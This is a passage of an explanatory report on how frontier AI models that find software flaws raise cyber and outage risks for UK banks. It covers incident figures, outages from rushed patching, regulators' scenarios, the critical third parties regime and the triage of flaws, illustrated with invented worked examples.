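This is weak evidence for the authorities' claim that frontier models exceed a skilled practitioner, since the attackers mostly used other models to do easy tasks quickly. It is much better evidence for their warning that firms with poor basic security would become "progressively more exposed", because an insurer with a forgotten access key was already in danger from models well behind the frontier.

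It also affects how much OpenAI's safeguards should reassure a bank. They don't stop a criminal who uses an open-weight model, and such a model doesn't have to match GPT-6.2 Astra to find an exposed key. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Criminals who already wanted to steal from banks or extort money from them will presumably still want to, and will be able to try more often.

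### The FCA's incident figures

UK financial firms reported 52% more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than at the May 2025 peak. According to Financial News, October's total was the second highest for any month in five years.

October was an unusual month. If incident numbers varied only by chance, with no trend, any given month would have a one-in-30 chance of ranking in the top two over five years. The rise also came soon after the NCSC began to see more AI-assisted attacks. It would be surprising if none of the incidents involved AI.

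But the total doesn't show how many did. To find out, the FCA would need to know which tools the attackers used, and a firm that has only just restored its services may not know. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead dozens of firms to report an incident, so a month with many reports could as easily result from one such break-in as from many new attackers.

The ranking gives another reason for caution. If October was the second-highest month in five years but well above every other month since May 2025, the highest must have come before that May, about a year or more before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The models that prompted the joint statement can't have caused that record, and a similar cause might explain much of what happened in October.

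The regulators wrote in their November practices that recent AI developments were already "having a material impact" on cyber risk by reducing the money, skill and time attackers need. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents thought frontier AI's cyber capabilities would have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The NCSC's observations support the regulators' view better than the October total does, because the NCSC identified the tools that attackers were using.

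## Why might fixing flaws faster cause outages?

A bank's repair to its own systems can go wrong and take down a service without any attack. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, pointed to this danger four days before the joint statement, when he told UK Finance's Growth Delivery Summit that new AI models could bring "quite significant disruption". According to Seers, he said this was because the models were getting better at finding vulnerabilities and banks would have to patch these quickly. He also used the phrase "the main driver of outages".

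It isn't certain what he thought the main driver was. Retail Banker International took him to mean patching, while Business Today's *UK regulator flags risks from powerful AI models disruptioning finance sector* (2026) took him to mean flaws that banks had left unfixed. UK Finance's *Growth Delivery Summit 2026* billed his session as a "Regulators' Fireside Chat", so there was probably no written speech to check. Patching is the more natural reading, because changing a working system often breaks it, whereas a security flaw usually does nothing until somebody exploits it.

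The models in the report are Mythos and "ChatGPT 5.5 Instant". The second name is a little odd, since AISI had tested GPT-5.5, and "Instant" is OpenAI's label for its quicker everyday chat models. Woods or the reporter may have confused the two OpenAI models.

On 4 June Woods went further in an interview with the Financial Times. National Technology News' *AI-driven cyber threats top banking risks, says PRA chief* quotes him as saying that the vulnerabilities AI was exposing in banks' systems would be "top of the list" if he had to pick an unsettled area that could lead to a significant problem. International conflicts added to his concern. He had apparently just blamed patching for outages, yet he also told banks to patch more and faster, presumably because he thought unpatched flaws were worse.

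### From a new flaw to a failed payment

AI finds more flaws, so software makers issue more fixes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The November update fixed more than 1,200, which the security firm Qualys put at nearly 20 times the figure for November 2025. The year-on-year multiple rose from about eight to nearly 20 because the November 2025 update was unusually small, even though Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November 2026 than in October.

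Most of these fixes reach a bank in bundles, but each bundle changes more code than before, and the bank's other suppliers are also sending larger or more frequent bundles. The bank also has to repair the flaws that AI finds in its own software. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

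More changes also leave less time to test each one. Suppose a bank has 1,000 hours of testing time a month. If it goes from 200 changes a month to 1,000, the time for each falls from five hours to one. It can hire more testers, but they need time to learn its systems and may have to wait for the same test copies of them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

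With less testing, more changes fail. In the bill-payment app, a patch might replace a library that encrypts messages, and the new version might drop an old encryption method that is no longer safe. If the payment server is ten years older than the app and supports only the old method, a patch that works as intended will still stop the two from communicating, and no customer will be able to pay a bill. An hour of testing against a copy of the payment server would expose the problem, but testing the app alone would not.

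Security patches are especially prone to causing outages because they often alter the parts of a system that everything else relies on, according to Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Itzchakov adds that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. AI can increase the risk. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI tool may find a vulnerability in seconds without identifying "what else breaks when you fix it".

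### An invented bank with 1,000 changes a month

Suppose, for illustration, that a bank makes 200 changes a month to its live systems and 1% of them fail. It should expect two failures a month. If the changes fail independently, the chance of at least one failure that month is 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

| Changes a month | Failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
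| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 86% |

If AI raises the number of changes to 1,000 and the failure rate stays at 1%, the bank should expect ten failures. If the rush doubles the failure rate, it should expect 20. To get back to two, the bank would have to cut the rate to 0.2%, a fifth of the original, while staff had less time for each change.

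Engineers reverse most failed changes within minutes, and many customers never notice. The regulators care more about how many failures outlast the impact tolerance, such as the 24 hours that the bank allows for app payments. If one failed change in a hundred takes longer than that to fix, two failures a month would breach the tolerance about once every four years, and ten a month would breach it more than once a year.

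The table assumes that failures are independent, but one faulty update installed on 300 servers is closer to a single failure affecting all of them than to 300 separate risks. A real bank would therefore probably have fewer bad days than the table implies, but the worst of them would be much worse.

### Why banks' old systems make it worse

Large banks often run their accounts on software that they installed decades ago and have extended ever since. The people who wrote it may have retired, and their successors may not know why a check is there or which other programs rely on it. Such software often lacks automated tests, so staff have to test changes by hand. It may also process payments day and night, which leaves only a short period, perhaps early on a Sunday, to install a patch and restart the system.

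Every connection between systems is another place where a change can cause trouble. The number of combinations to test can grow much faster than the number of systems. Twenty systems can form 190 pairs and 40 can form 780, although no bank connects every system to every other. A bank that has bought several smaller banks may also have inherited their systems, with temporary links that nobody replaced.

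In February 2021 the FCA published a review of about a million technology changes that firms had made in 2019. Changes succeeded more often at firms with a smaller share of old technology, and at firms that released smaller changes more frequently. The second finding means that frequent change isn't dangerous in itself. A firm that makes 50 small changes a week, and tests each one automatically, may be safer than a firm that makes one huge change a quarter. The danger comes when a firm set up for quarterly changes suddenly has to make them weekly. The review can't prove that old technology caused the failures, since firms that neglect their systems may also be careless about testing. But the explanation fits what engineers say about old systems.

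American officials gave a similar account of a series of outages in November 2026. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said organisations were pushing new technology "on top of really old computer systems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). John Cosgrove, a security consultant quoted by The Straits Times, partly blamed the banks, which he said had focused their use of AI on short-term efficiency and cost-cutting and so built up a technical deficit.

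An outage at one bank can also disrupt others. JPMorgan Chase's system failure on Monday 16 November delayed transactions elsewhere, because a bottleneck at one bank holds up the banks that exchange payments with it, according to KIRO 7's *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry* (2026). If several banks install the same faulty patch on the same day, their systems may all fail at once.

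### Is patching the main cause of outages?

The British figures support a weaker version of Woods's claim. In 2018 the FCA said that poor management of IT changes had caused about a fifth of the incidents firms reported to it over the previous year. That made it one of the most common causes, but a fifth is far from a majority. The figure also includes changes other than patches, such as new products, upgrades and moves to new systems, like the one that went badly at TSB in 2018. For 2022 and 2023, the FCA named problems at third parties as the leading cause.

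The Treasury Committee collected its own figures in 2025 by writing to large banks and building societies. Nine of them reported 158 failures over about two years, with at least 803 hours of unplanned outages in total. That averages roughly five hours per failure, which would be well within a 24-hour tolerance, though a few outages could have been much longer. IBS Intelligence's *UK banks suffer 803 hours of IT outages blame ageing legacy systems* attributes the outages to old technology. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, instead stressed suppliers, saying at a later hearing on AI that third-party risk had been "clearly a bit of a trend" in the banks' replies, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

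These explanations overlap more than the categories suggest. If a cloud company installs a faulty patch and a bank's app stops working, the bank can truthfully report a third-party problem, even though a change caused it. If the patch failed because the bank's end of the connection was 20 years old, the bank could just as accurately blame legacy technology. The official categories therefore probably understate how many outages begin with a change. They still don't show that patches are the main cause. Woods may have been drawing on PRA data that the public can't see, or on experience.

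The best-known failed update came from the American security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file to help its software recognise new methods of attack. The software supplied 20 values, but the file called for a 21st. When the software looked for the missing value, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. The automated check that should have caught the mistake was also faulty. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

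The company withdrew the file within 80 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, many of which staff had to repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage disrupted the London Stock Exchange's company news service, though trading continued.

CrowdStrike sent out files like this one quickly to keep up with attackers, which is also why banks now patch quickly, although this file wasn't a patch for a vulnerability. For a bank that used the software, the crash would have counted as a third-party failure, even though its direct cause was a change.

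The outages of November 2026 are more directly relevant, though their causes are disputed. Within about a week, Microsoft's email service failed, the American aviation regulator halted flights nationwide, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a classified network, and customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble with their accounts. Stanciuc relays a Washington Sun report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the outages. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages.

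Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), a fact-check from 18 November, rated the Washington Sun's claim misleading because the official explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the aviation regulator contradicted it. KIRO 7 attributed JPMorgan's outage to a software bug in its hardware systems. A bad patch could have introduced the bug, as updates often do, but it could equally have been an old bug that surfaced that day.

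The evidence about Bank of America became stronger six days later. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, blamed the recent glitches on real-time patching against AI threats. This explanation is fairly convenient for a bank because it presents the outage as a side effect of diligence. But Moynihan was also admitting that the banks' own repairs had interrupted their services, and he was in a better position to know than the anonymous sources. AI-driven patching has therefore very probably disrupted at least one large bank, but it is much less clear that it explains the whole series of outages, which American officials said were unconnected.

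### When to patch fast and when to wait

A bank that patches slowly to avoid outages gives attackers more time to exploit flaws. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. The comparison is fair for serious flaws, but most software flaws are minor, and banks have thousands of them.

The Straits Times reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. The true share must be higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and others haven't happened yet. Still, a bank that rushed out all 100,000 patches would risk an outage with each one, mostly to fix flaws that nobody was exploiting.

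Suppose, again with invented figures, that a week of testing would cut the chance that a patch fails from 5% to 1%. A failed patch would cost the bank £1 million, and an attack through the open flaw would cost £20 million. Skipping the tests adds £40,000 in expected outage costs (4% of £1 million). Waiting a week adds an expected attack cost of £20 million multiplied by seven times the daily chance of an attack. Waiting therefore costs less only if that daily chance is below about one in 3,500.

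If the flaw is on the bank's login page and criminals already have an exploit, the daily chance of an attack might be 1%. Waiting would cost an expected £1.4 million, so the bank should patch at once and accept the risk of an outage. If the flaw is on an internal machine that few people can reach, the daily chance might be one in 100,000. Waiting would cost an expected £1,400, so the bank should test the patch first.

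The decision is hard for central systems that attackers can reach. Suppose the same 1% daily risk applied to the system that holds every customer's balance, and a failed patch there would cost £50 million. Skipping the tests would add £2 million in expected costs, compared with £1.4 million for waiting. The bank would do better than either by blocking the attacker's route to the flaw while it tests the patch.

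Comparing the risks in money also ignores whether the damage can be undone. A bank can usually reverse a bad patch, but it can't recall customers' data once a thief has copied it, which is a reason to patch quickly when personal data is at stake. The damage from a patch that silently corrupts account records is nearly as hard to undo, which is a reason to patch more slowly in systems where an error could spread for days before anyone noticed it.

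AI makes it more dangerous to delay a patch, because attackers can use it to write an exploit within hours. It also increases the number of patches, which makes each rushed change more likely to fail. In their November practices, the regulators encouraged automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which Financial News explains as automatic patching that doesn't interrupt the service. This avoids the restart, but the patch can still contain a mistake, and many old systems don't support hot patching.

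Steinhauer expects the strain to ease because the number of patches will peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems in their software. That may be right in the long run, but much of the work remained in early November, when only about a tenth of the confirmed flaws on Anthropic's dashboard had a patch.

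## How could attacks on firms threaten the whole financial system?

An outage at one bank mostly hurts that bank and its customers. The financial system is in danger when many firms fail together, or when other firms can't operate without the one that fails.

Suppose a country has 20 banks, each with a 1% chance of a payments outage on any day. If the outages are independent, six or more banks will be down on the same day about once in 80,000 years. But if six of the banks use the same piece of software, and it has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, those six will go down together about once every three years. These figures are invented, but real banks that are each reliable can also form a fragile system if they depend on the same software.

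Financial firms share a lot of technology, some of it from little-known suppliers. On 31 January 2023 criminals attacked ION, a software company that helped brokers process derivatives trades. The attack affected 42 of its clients. Some brokers went back to processing trades by hand, and an American regulator had to delay its weekly figures on traders' positions. Markets stayed open, so a shared supplier can fail without causing a crisis.

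Banks also rely on the same security products. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, gives the example of Palo Alto Networks, an American security company. The company's May update covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, while its updates usually cover fewer than five. Most of the findings came from frontier models scanning the company's code.

### One flaw, six banks

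Suppose six banks depend on the same open-source library to read incoming payment messages. The two largest run it on their own servers. The other four pay one company to process their payments, and that company runs the library for all four.

A criminal gang uses an AI model to find a flaw in the library. At seven on a Tuesday morning, the gang takes control of the first large bank's payment server by sending a message that exploits the flaw, and starts altering records. By nine, the bank's staff have noticed that the totals don't match. They switch off outgoing payments because they no longer know which records are correct.

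The bank reports the flaw, and at eleven the volunteers who maintain the library publish a patch, which also shows other criminals where the flaw is. Nobody has attacked the second large bank, but it now turns its server off rather than run it exposed. The processing company does the same, so payments stop at its four client banks too.

Six banks have now stopped sending payments, although the gang has broken into only one. The FPC listed the "precautionary shutdown of a shared service" among the ways that disruption could spread. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reported on 22 October that security agencies were urging organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline, advice that could lead to such a shutdown. The advice is sound for a single bank, but if many banks went offline at once, they would disrupt payments.

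At two o'clock the processing company finishes testing the patch and restarts, and its four clients come back online at the same time. Sharing a supplier helps them, because one team has done the work for all four. The second large bank's first attempt fails because the patched library rejects an old message format, and the bank doesn't restore payments until half past four. The first bank also has to work out which records the gang altered, so it stays down until Friday.

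Banks that have never used the library are affected too. Suppose the first bank normally sends and receives £1 billion an hour, and can now receive but not send. After five hours it holds £5 billion more than usual, and the other banks have £5 billion less for their own payments. Some of them delay payments until money comes in, which leaves others short. The payment system's operator can tell everyone to stop paying the first bank, but then that bank's customers don't receive their wages. The Bank of England can lend cash to the other banks against good collateral, so a shortage like this needn't make any of them fail.

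If the payment systems stay open late enough to clear the backlog, five of the six banks meet the FPC's same-day tolerance for critical payments, but the first bank misses it by three days.

A more patient gang could have done far more damage by breaking into both large banks and the processing company before altering anything. All six banks would then have been down until about Friday. The gang would have had to adapt its attack to three different networks, work that once took scarce experts a long time and that an AI model could speed up.

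### Infrastructure, power and confidence

Banks can rarely find a substitute for a failed financial market infrastructure (FMI), such as a payment system or clearing house, whereas a customer whose bank is down may have an account at another bank. Large payments such as house purchases go through CHAPS, which the Bank of England runs. On 20 October 2014, the settlement system that CHAPS relies on stopped for most of the working day because earlier software changes had introduced defects. The Bank kept CHAPS open into the evening and cleared the day's payments, but some home buyers waited hours for their keys.

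An attack could take longer to fix, because staff couldn't safely restart until they knew every balance was right. The uncertainty would also affect traders if the attack hit a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and collects cash every day from members whose positions have lost value. If it couldn't work out those amounts, its members wouldn't know what they owed, and some might stop trading.

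Finance also depends on energy and telecoms. A bank's data centre can run on generators during a power cut, but that doesn't help much if shops can't take cards and customers have no phone signal. Attacks on other industries can also hurt banks through their borrowers. In 2025 an attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover from making cars for about five weeks, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company and its suppliers. British banks could absorb the losses from one such attack, but attacks on 20 large manufacturers in one month would be harder to absorb because many borrowers might miss repayments at the same time.

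Customers' confidence is harder to predict. A customer looking at a blank app can't tell whether the bank has installed a faulty patch or lost the money. In the invented case, savers might also withdraw money from banks that still work, after hearing that they use the same library. Savers can now do this very quickly. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, though they were worried about investment losses rather than hackers. British deposit insurance covers up to £120,000 per person at each bank, which gives most people less reason to panic. But it pays out when a bank fails, so it doesn't help someone whose rent is due while the app is down.

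No known cyber attack has caused a banking crisis. This is good evidence that the system can cope with the attacks it has faced, but most of those came from people who could work on only a few targets at a time. Even before Mythos appeared, 82% of respondents to the Bank's industry survey for the first half of 2026 named cyber attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26% called it the biggest.

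### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain

The FPC discussed frontier AI at its meeting on 26 June (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026) and published its assessment in the July report. The committee thought the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on three factors.

The risk depends partly on how much further the models improve. Better models help both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one overlooked weakness, which may be in a supplier's product.

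The risk also depends on how quickly attackers get frontier models. The FPC expected restricted access and high prices to delay misuse but not prevent it. Criminals could get round a model's safeguards, take over a trusted user's account or steal the model, and the cost of running models has been falling. The FPC also cited evidence that open-weight models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Open-weight models are cheaper to run and their safeguards are often easy to remove, so they could become dangerous before they catch up.

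The last factor is how fast firms adapt. After a bank finds a possible flaw, it must check that it is real, judge how serious it is, trace the affected systems, give the job to the right team, write or obtain a fix, test it and install it. Suppose AI cuts the time to find a flaw from a week to an hour, but the other steps still take three weeks. The bank saves about a quarter of the total time. An attacker has fewer steps to take and may save a much larger share, so delays in the bank's manual steps do more harm.

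The FPC combined these factors into three scenarios. It called them indicative and gave no probabilities.

| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's hacking skill** | No rapid improvement | Improves, but still can't reliably attack well-defended targets at scale on its own | Improves rapidly |
| **Attackers' access** | Spreads slowly | Not stated | Spreads quickly, through leaks or open-weight models |
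| **Firms' response** | Fast enough | Good at large firms, uneven elsewhere | Too slow |
| **Unfixed flaws** | Roughly stable | Not the main problem | Rise sharply |
| **Main danger** | Constant strain from patching | Failures at shared suppliers or in energy and telecoms | A cyber attack across the whole system |

Firms patch far more in all three scenarios, so the risk of outages from faulty patches rises even in the best one. In that scenario, banks may also come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix flaws in their software. Banks already buy much of their AI from other companies. A survey by the Bank and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the AI systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

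The six-bank example belongs in the middle case. The large banks in it respond sensibly, and most of the disruption comes from a component they share. In the worst case, many flaws in shared components would be open to attack at the same time. Banks would rush out untested patches, and suppliers might be unable to help all their clients at once. The disruption could spread from payments to trading, clearing and settlement.

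The middle case differs from the worst largely in whether firms can fix flaws as fast as people find them. If a bank learns of 500 flaws a month and fixes 500, its backlog stays level. If AI raises the number found to 1,500 a month and the bank doubles its repairs to 1,000, the backlog still grows by 6,000 in a year.

By early December the best case no longer seemed achievable. The Zero Energy results had shown that AI's hacking ability was improving rapidly, and criminals were already using cheap open models. The published evidence best fits the middle case, because nobody had shown that a model could reliably beat a well-defended network with a security team watching it. It is hard to say how close British banks were to the worst case, because the number of flaws they had left unfixed was not public.

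The FPC returned to the subject on 26 November, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It wrote that frontier AI had kept improving since July, notably AI agents and open-weight models, and that cyber and operational risks were becoming "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It added that shared technologies and suppliers were tying the financial system more closely together.

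### Harder scenarios and faster recovery

On 9 July, two days after the first of these assessments, Bailey answered questions about frontier AI from Meg Hillier, the chair of the Treasury Committee. He wrote that the technology "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario. Firms could therefore expect harder tests under the existing rules. Their controls and recovery plans would have to work against more severe attacks, with less time to react.

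In its old test, the first large bank in the example might have assumed that it was the only victim, so it could borrow engineers from a supplier and send urgent payments through the second large bank. In a harder test, the second bank is down too and five other clients also need the supplier's help. Bailey wanted firms to plan for attacks on their suppliers' systems and make sure they could restore service afterwards.

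He also wrote that the Bank was considering whether firms' current ability to recover was good enough. He gave two examples of what the Bank might expect for systems that support services critical to UK financial stability.

One option is the bare-metal rebuild that some firms already practise, but done in an isolated environment. Otherwise, any program an intruder had hidden elsewhere in the network could infect the new system as soon as staff connected it. In the example, the first bank would need clean hardware, trusted copies of its software and data, fresh passwords and a patched version of the library. If it had these ready and had practised, it might be back on Wednesday instead of Friday. The equipment would sit unused most of the time, which is expensive, and the bank would still have to work out which of Tuesday's records to trust.

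The other is a stand-in facility, which provides a minimum level of service while the main system is down. Card networks similarly approve some purchases on a bank's behalf when its computers don't respond. A stand-in for the first bank might pay only wages, rent and benefits, using Monday night's balances and a limit for each customer. The limit would reduce the bank's losses if people spent money they no longer had. The facility would also need different software from the main system, since using the same library would give it the same flaw.

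Bailey had not committed the Bank to either idea. If the Bank came to expect them, it would go further than the authorities did in May, when they said they were introducing no new expectations.

He also said firms might work together more, including through shared protective systems and joint recovery plans. That could help with problems no bank can solve alone, such as deciding which of six banks a supplier should restore first.

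Hillier asked who led on cyber security for financial services. Bailey called cyber resilience a shared responsibility of regulators, government and national security authorities, and noted that the Treasury was the lead government department for the sector. His answer was accurate but didn't make clear who would take the difficult decisions in the first hour of an attack on several banks. He described firms' preparedness only in general terms because the details were confidential. A list of badly prepared banks would be useful to criminals, but confidentiality leaves MPs with little evidence for judging whether the Bank's response is working.

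### Critical third parties

If one supplier's failure could stop payments at dozens of banks, supervising each bank separately isn't enough. The UK introduced the critical third parties regime to address this, and it came into force on 1 January 2025 (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026). Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). The regulators normally recommend candidates, but HM Treasury (2024) says it can also designate a supplier without a recommendation.

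The regime had been in force for 18 months when the Treasury designated the first four suppliers, all cloud and technology companies, on 10 July 2026. They were Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA began overseeing them three days later. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* that when the same companies serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

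On 17 November the Treasury added five more, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These suppliers are more specialised. BlackRock runs Aladdin, a platform that other investors use to manage their portfolios, and Bloomberg supplies market data and trading tools. Broadridge processes trades, while Bottomline and Form3 provide payment technology to banks.

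Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. They must also manage their cyber risks, control changes to their services, test how they would cope with disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and their clients. The rules on changes matter particularly now because a faulty patch at a cloud company could disrupt services at as many banks as an attack.

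The regulators can publicly criticise a designated supplier, or restrict or forbid its services to financial firms, but they can't fine it. The power to restrict or forbid services is hard to use against a large cloud company, because a ban would cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent. The regulators will probably depend on inspection, persuasion and the supplier's concern for its reputation. The authorities are also working out who should pay for the oversight. They want views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

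Oversight covers only specific services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The nine designated suppliers don't include Anthropic or OpenAI, although the Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI providers to be designated. Google and Microsoft are designated and also sell AI, but not every AI product they offer automatically comes under supervision.

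The regime would probably have done little for the six banks in the example, because volunteers maintain the library and a processing company with four small clients might not be important enough to designate. The Treasury expects the number of designations to stay small. UK Finance (2026) summarised the FPC's July assessment for the industry and wrote that critical third party "status is not the boundary of what matters". Bailey made a similar point about important suppliers that fall below the threshold, some of which serve several industries.

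### What a stress test can show

The Bank's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) will include a frontier AI scenario in 2027. In a cyber stress test, firms respond to a hypothetical attack. In the 2022 test, for example, the Bank asked firms how they would cope with an attack that corrupted the data behind retail payments. It then published general findings and didn't pass or fail individual firms. In CBEST, by contrast, hired testers attack live systems, while the better-known stress tests of bank capital estimate whether a bank could survive large losses.

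In the six-bank example, such a test would start with the Bank describing the attack and how it unfolds. Each bank would say which services it would lose, how long it would take to restore them, and how it would look after customers in the meantime. The Bank would then compare the answers, which no single firm can do, and might find that plans that look reasonable separately conflict. For example, each of the six banks might expect 20 engineers from the same supplier, which has only 40. Or the two large banks might each plan to send urgent payments through the other.

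The test could also show whether enough critical payments would go through on the day, and which services the banks should restore first. Its main weakness is that the banks' answers are predictions. A bank that says it can rebuild its payment server in 24 hours may never have tried. The test also doesn't measure how likely the attack is, and a scenario the Bank writes early in the year may look dated by the time it publishes its findings. The results would be more convincing if banks had to support their most important estimates with evidence from a real rebuild.

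The authorities are running other exercises before the 2027 test. In October CMORG simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned to practise their own response to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents in December, according to Business Quarter. The December exercise covers who does what in the first hours, which would otherwise wait until 2027.

### The Systemic Resilience Council

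The Bank has also set up a Systemic Resilience Council, where senior industry figures are to coordinate their response to risks to the whole financial system. The council first met on 2 December. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) says the Bank had outlined the plan in its November report. CMORG already brings firms and authorities together, so the council will add most if its members are senior enough to commit their firms' money and staff to joint projects.

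Reuters, citing two people briefed on the discussions, reported that at the first meeting the Bank urged lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible. This encryption is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break some of the methods banks use now. The same week, Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported that regulators wanted banks and insurers to have contingency plans for weaknesses in their encryption, because advances in AI had made the outlook less certain.

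Encryption is an extreme case of a shared component. Banks use a few standard methods to identify customers, check digital signatures and protect messages to one another. If one of those methods failed, nearly every bank would have the same problem on the same day, and no single supplier could fix it.

Under the NCSC's timetable, organisations should find out where they use vulnerable encryption and plan the change by the end of 2028, upgrade priority systems by the end of 2031 and finish by 2035. The FPC has said that the most important financial institutions should aim to move faster, but the Bank has not announced a new deadline. Moving faster also has risks, because to replace its encryption a bank has to change applications, hardware and connections to other firms, many of them in its oldest and most important systems. Its engineers would be doing this while already struggling to keep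 up with patches.

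## How can a firm fix more flaws in less time?

Frontier AI has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than the other steps of remediation, which range from keeping an inventory of systems to undoing a patch that goes wrong. After the joint statement, the FCA asked firms how they were using the new models, and it published their answers on 2 September. Firms said they were finding flaws faster than they could respond to them. Even after experts rejected a large share of the models' findings, enough real flaws remained to strain the engineers who had to fix them.

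The FCA gives a useful list of likely bottlenecks: checking that findings are real, engineers' time, testing patches, approving emergency changes and proving that a flaw is closed. The list is based on what firms told the FCA, not on measured repair times, and the FCA doesn't say how many firms it spoke to.

### Inventory and discovery

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man puts a complete inventory first in its advice on preparing for a rush of patches, because a bank can't patch a system it has forgotten.

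The American credit-reference company Equifax shows what can happen without one. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, published a patch for a serious flaw. Equifax told its staff to install it within 48 hours, a deadline that would look strict even now. But the notice didn't reach the people responsible for one old website, where customers disputed errors in their credit records, and a scan the following week failed to spot the flaw there. The website stayed unpatched, and in May attackers got in through it and stole data on about 147 million Americans and nearly 14 million people in Britain. In 2023 the FCA fined Equifax's British subsidiary £11.2 million for failing to oversee the security of data it had sent to its parent.

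Inventories go out of date because teams buy software without telling anyone, mergers bring in unfamiliar systems, and programmers add libraries that contain other libraries. Automatic network scans and suppliers' lists of components help. Under the CMORG guidance of June 2026, each part of the inventory should also have a clear owner, which saves time because the security team knows whom to contact. Financial Institutions News reports that the inventory should cover internet-facing systems, user identities, AI systems and connections to suppliers. Banks already have a starting point because the operational resilience rules require them to map what their important business services depend on.

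Firms have traditionally been slow to find flaws because they checked only at intervals, for example by scanning every month and hiring testers once a year. A flaw that appeared the day after a scan could go unnoticed until the next one. Continuous scanning removes that delay, and AI models can find flaws that older scanners miss.

Finding more flaws doesn't protect a firm unless it fixes them. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports the NCSC's advice that AI-assisted discovery works only if an organisation has the staff and processes to deal with what it finds. Some of the firms in the FCA's review therefore began with a narrow trial, to see where the work got stuck before they used a model more widely. This is sensible for a small firm, but it can't wait long, because attackers can scan the same internet-facing systems.

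### Triage, and a queue that grows

Triage, which means sorting findings by urgency, matters more as the number of findings rises. For example, if a bank could fix 250 flaws a week and found more than that, it would have to choose which to fix first.

| Findings a week | Fixes a week | Backlog after 12 weeks | Time needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 250 | 600 | 2.4 weeks |
| 900 | 250 | 7,800 | 31 weeks |

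The last column assumes that new findings stop arriving, which they won't. Findings have only tripled, but the backlog is 13 times as large because it grows each week by the difference between findings and fixes, which has risen from 50 to 650. To keep up, the bank would have to make 3.6 times as many fixes as before, and every extra change to a working system could cause an outage.

If the bank fixes flaws in the order it finds them, a dangerous one that arrives at the end of week 12 waits 31 weeks. If staff first sort each week's 900 flaws and judge that 5% are both dangerous and reachable by an attacker, the bank can fix those 45 in the week they arrive and still have room for 205 others. The backlog still reaches 7,800 after 12 weeks, but it contains none of the flaws that staff judged both dangerous and reachable.

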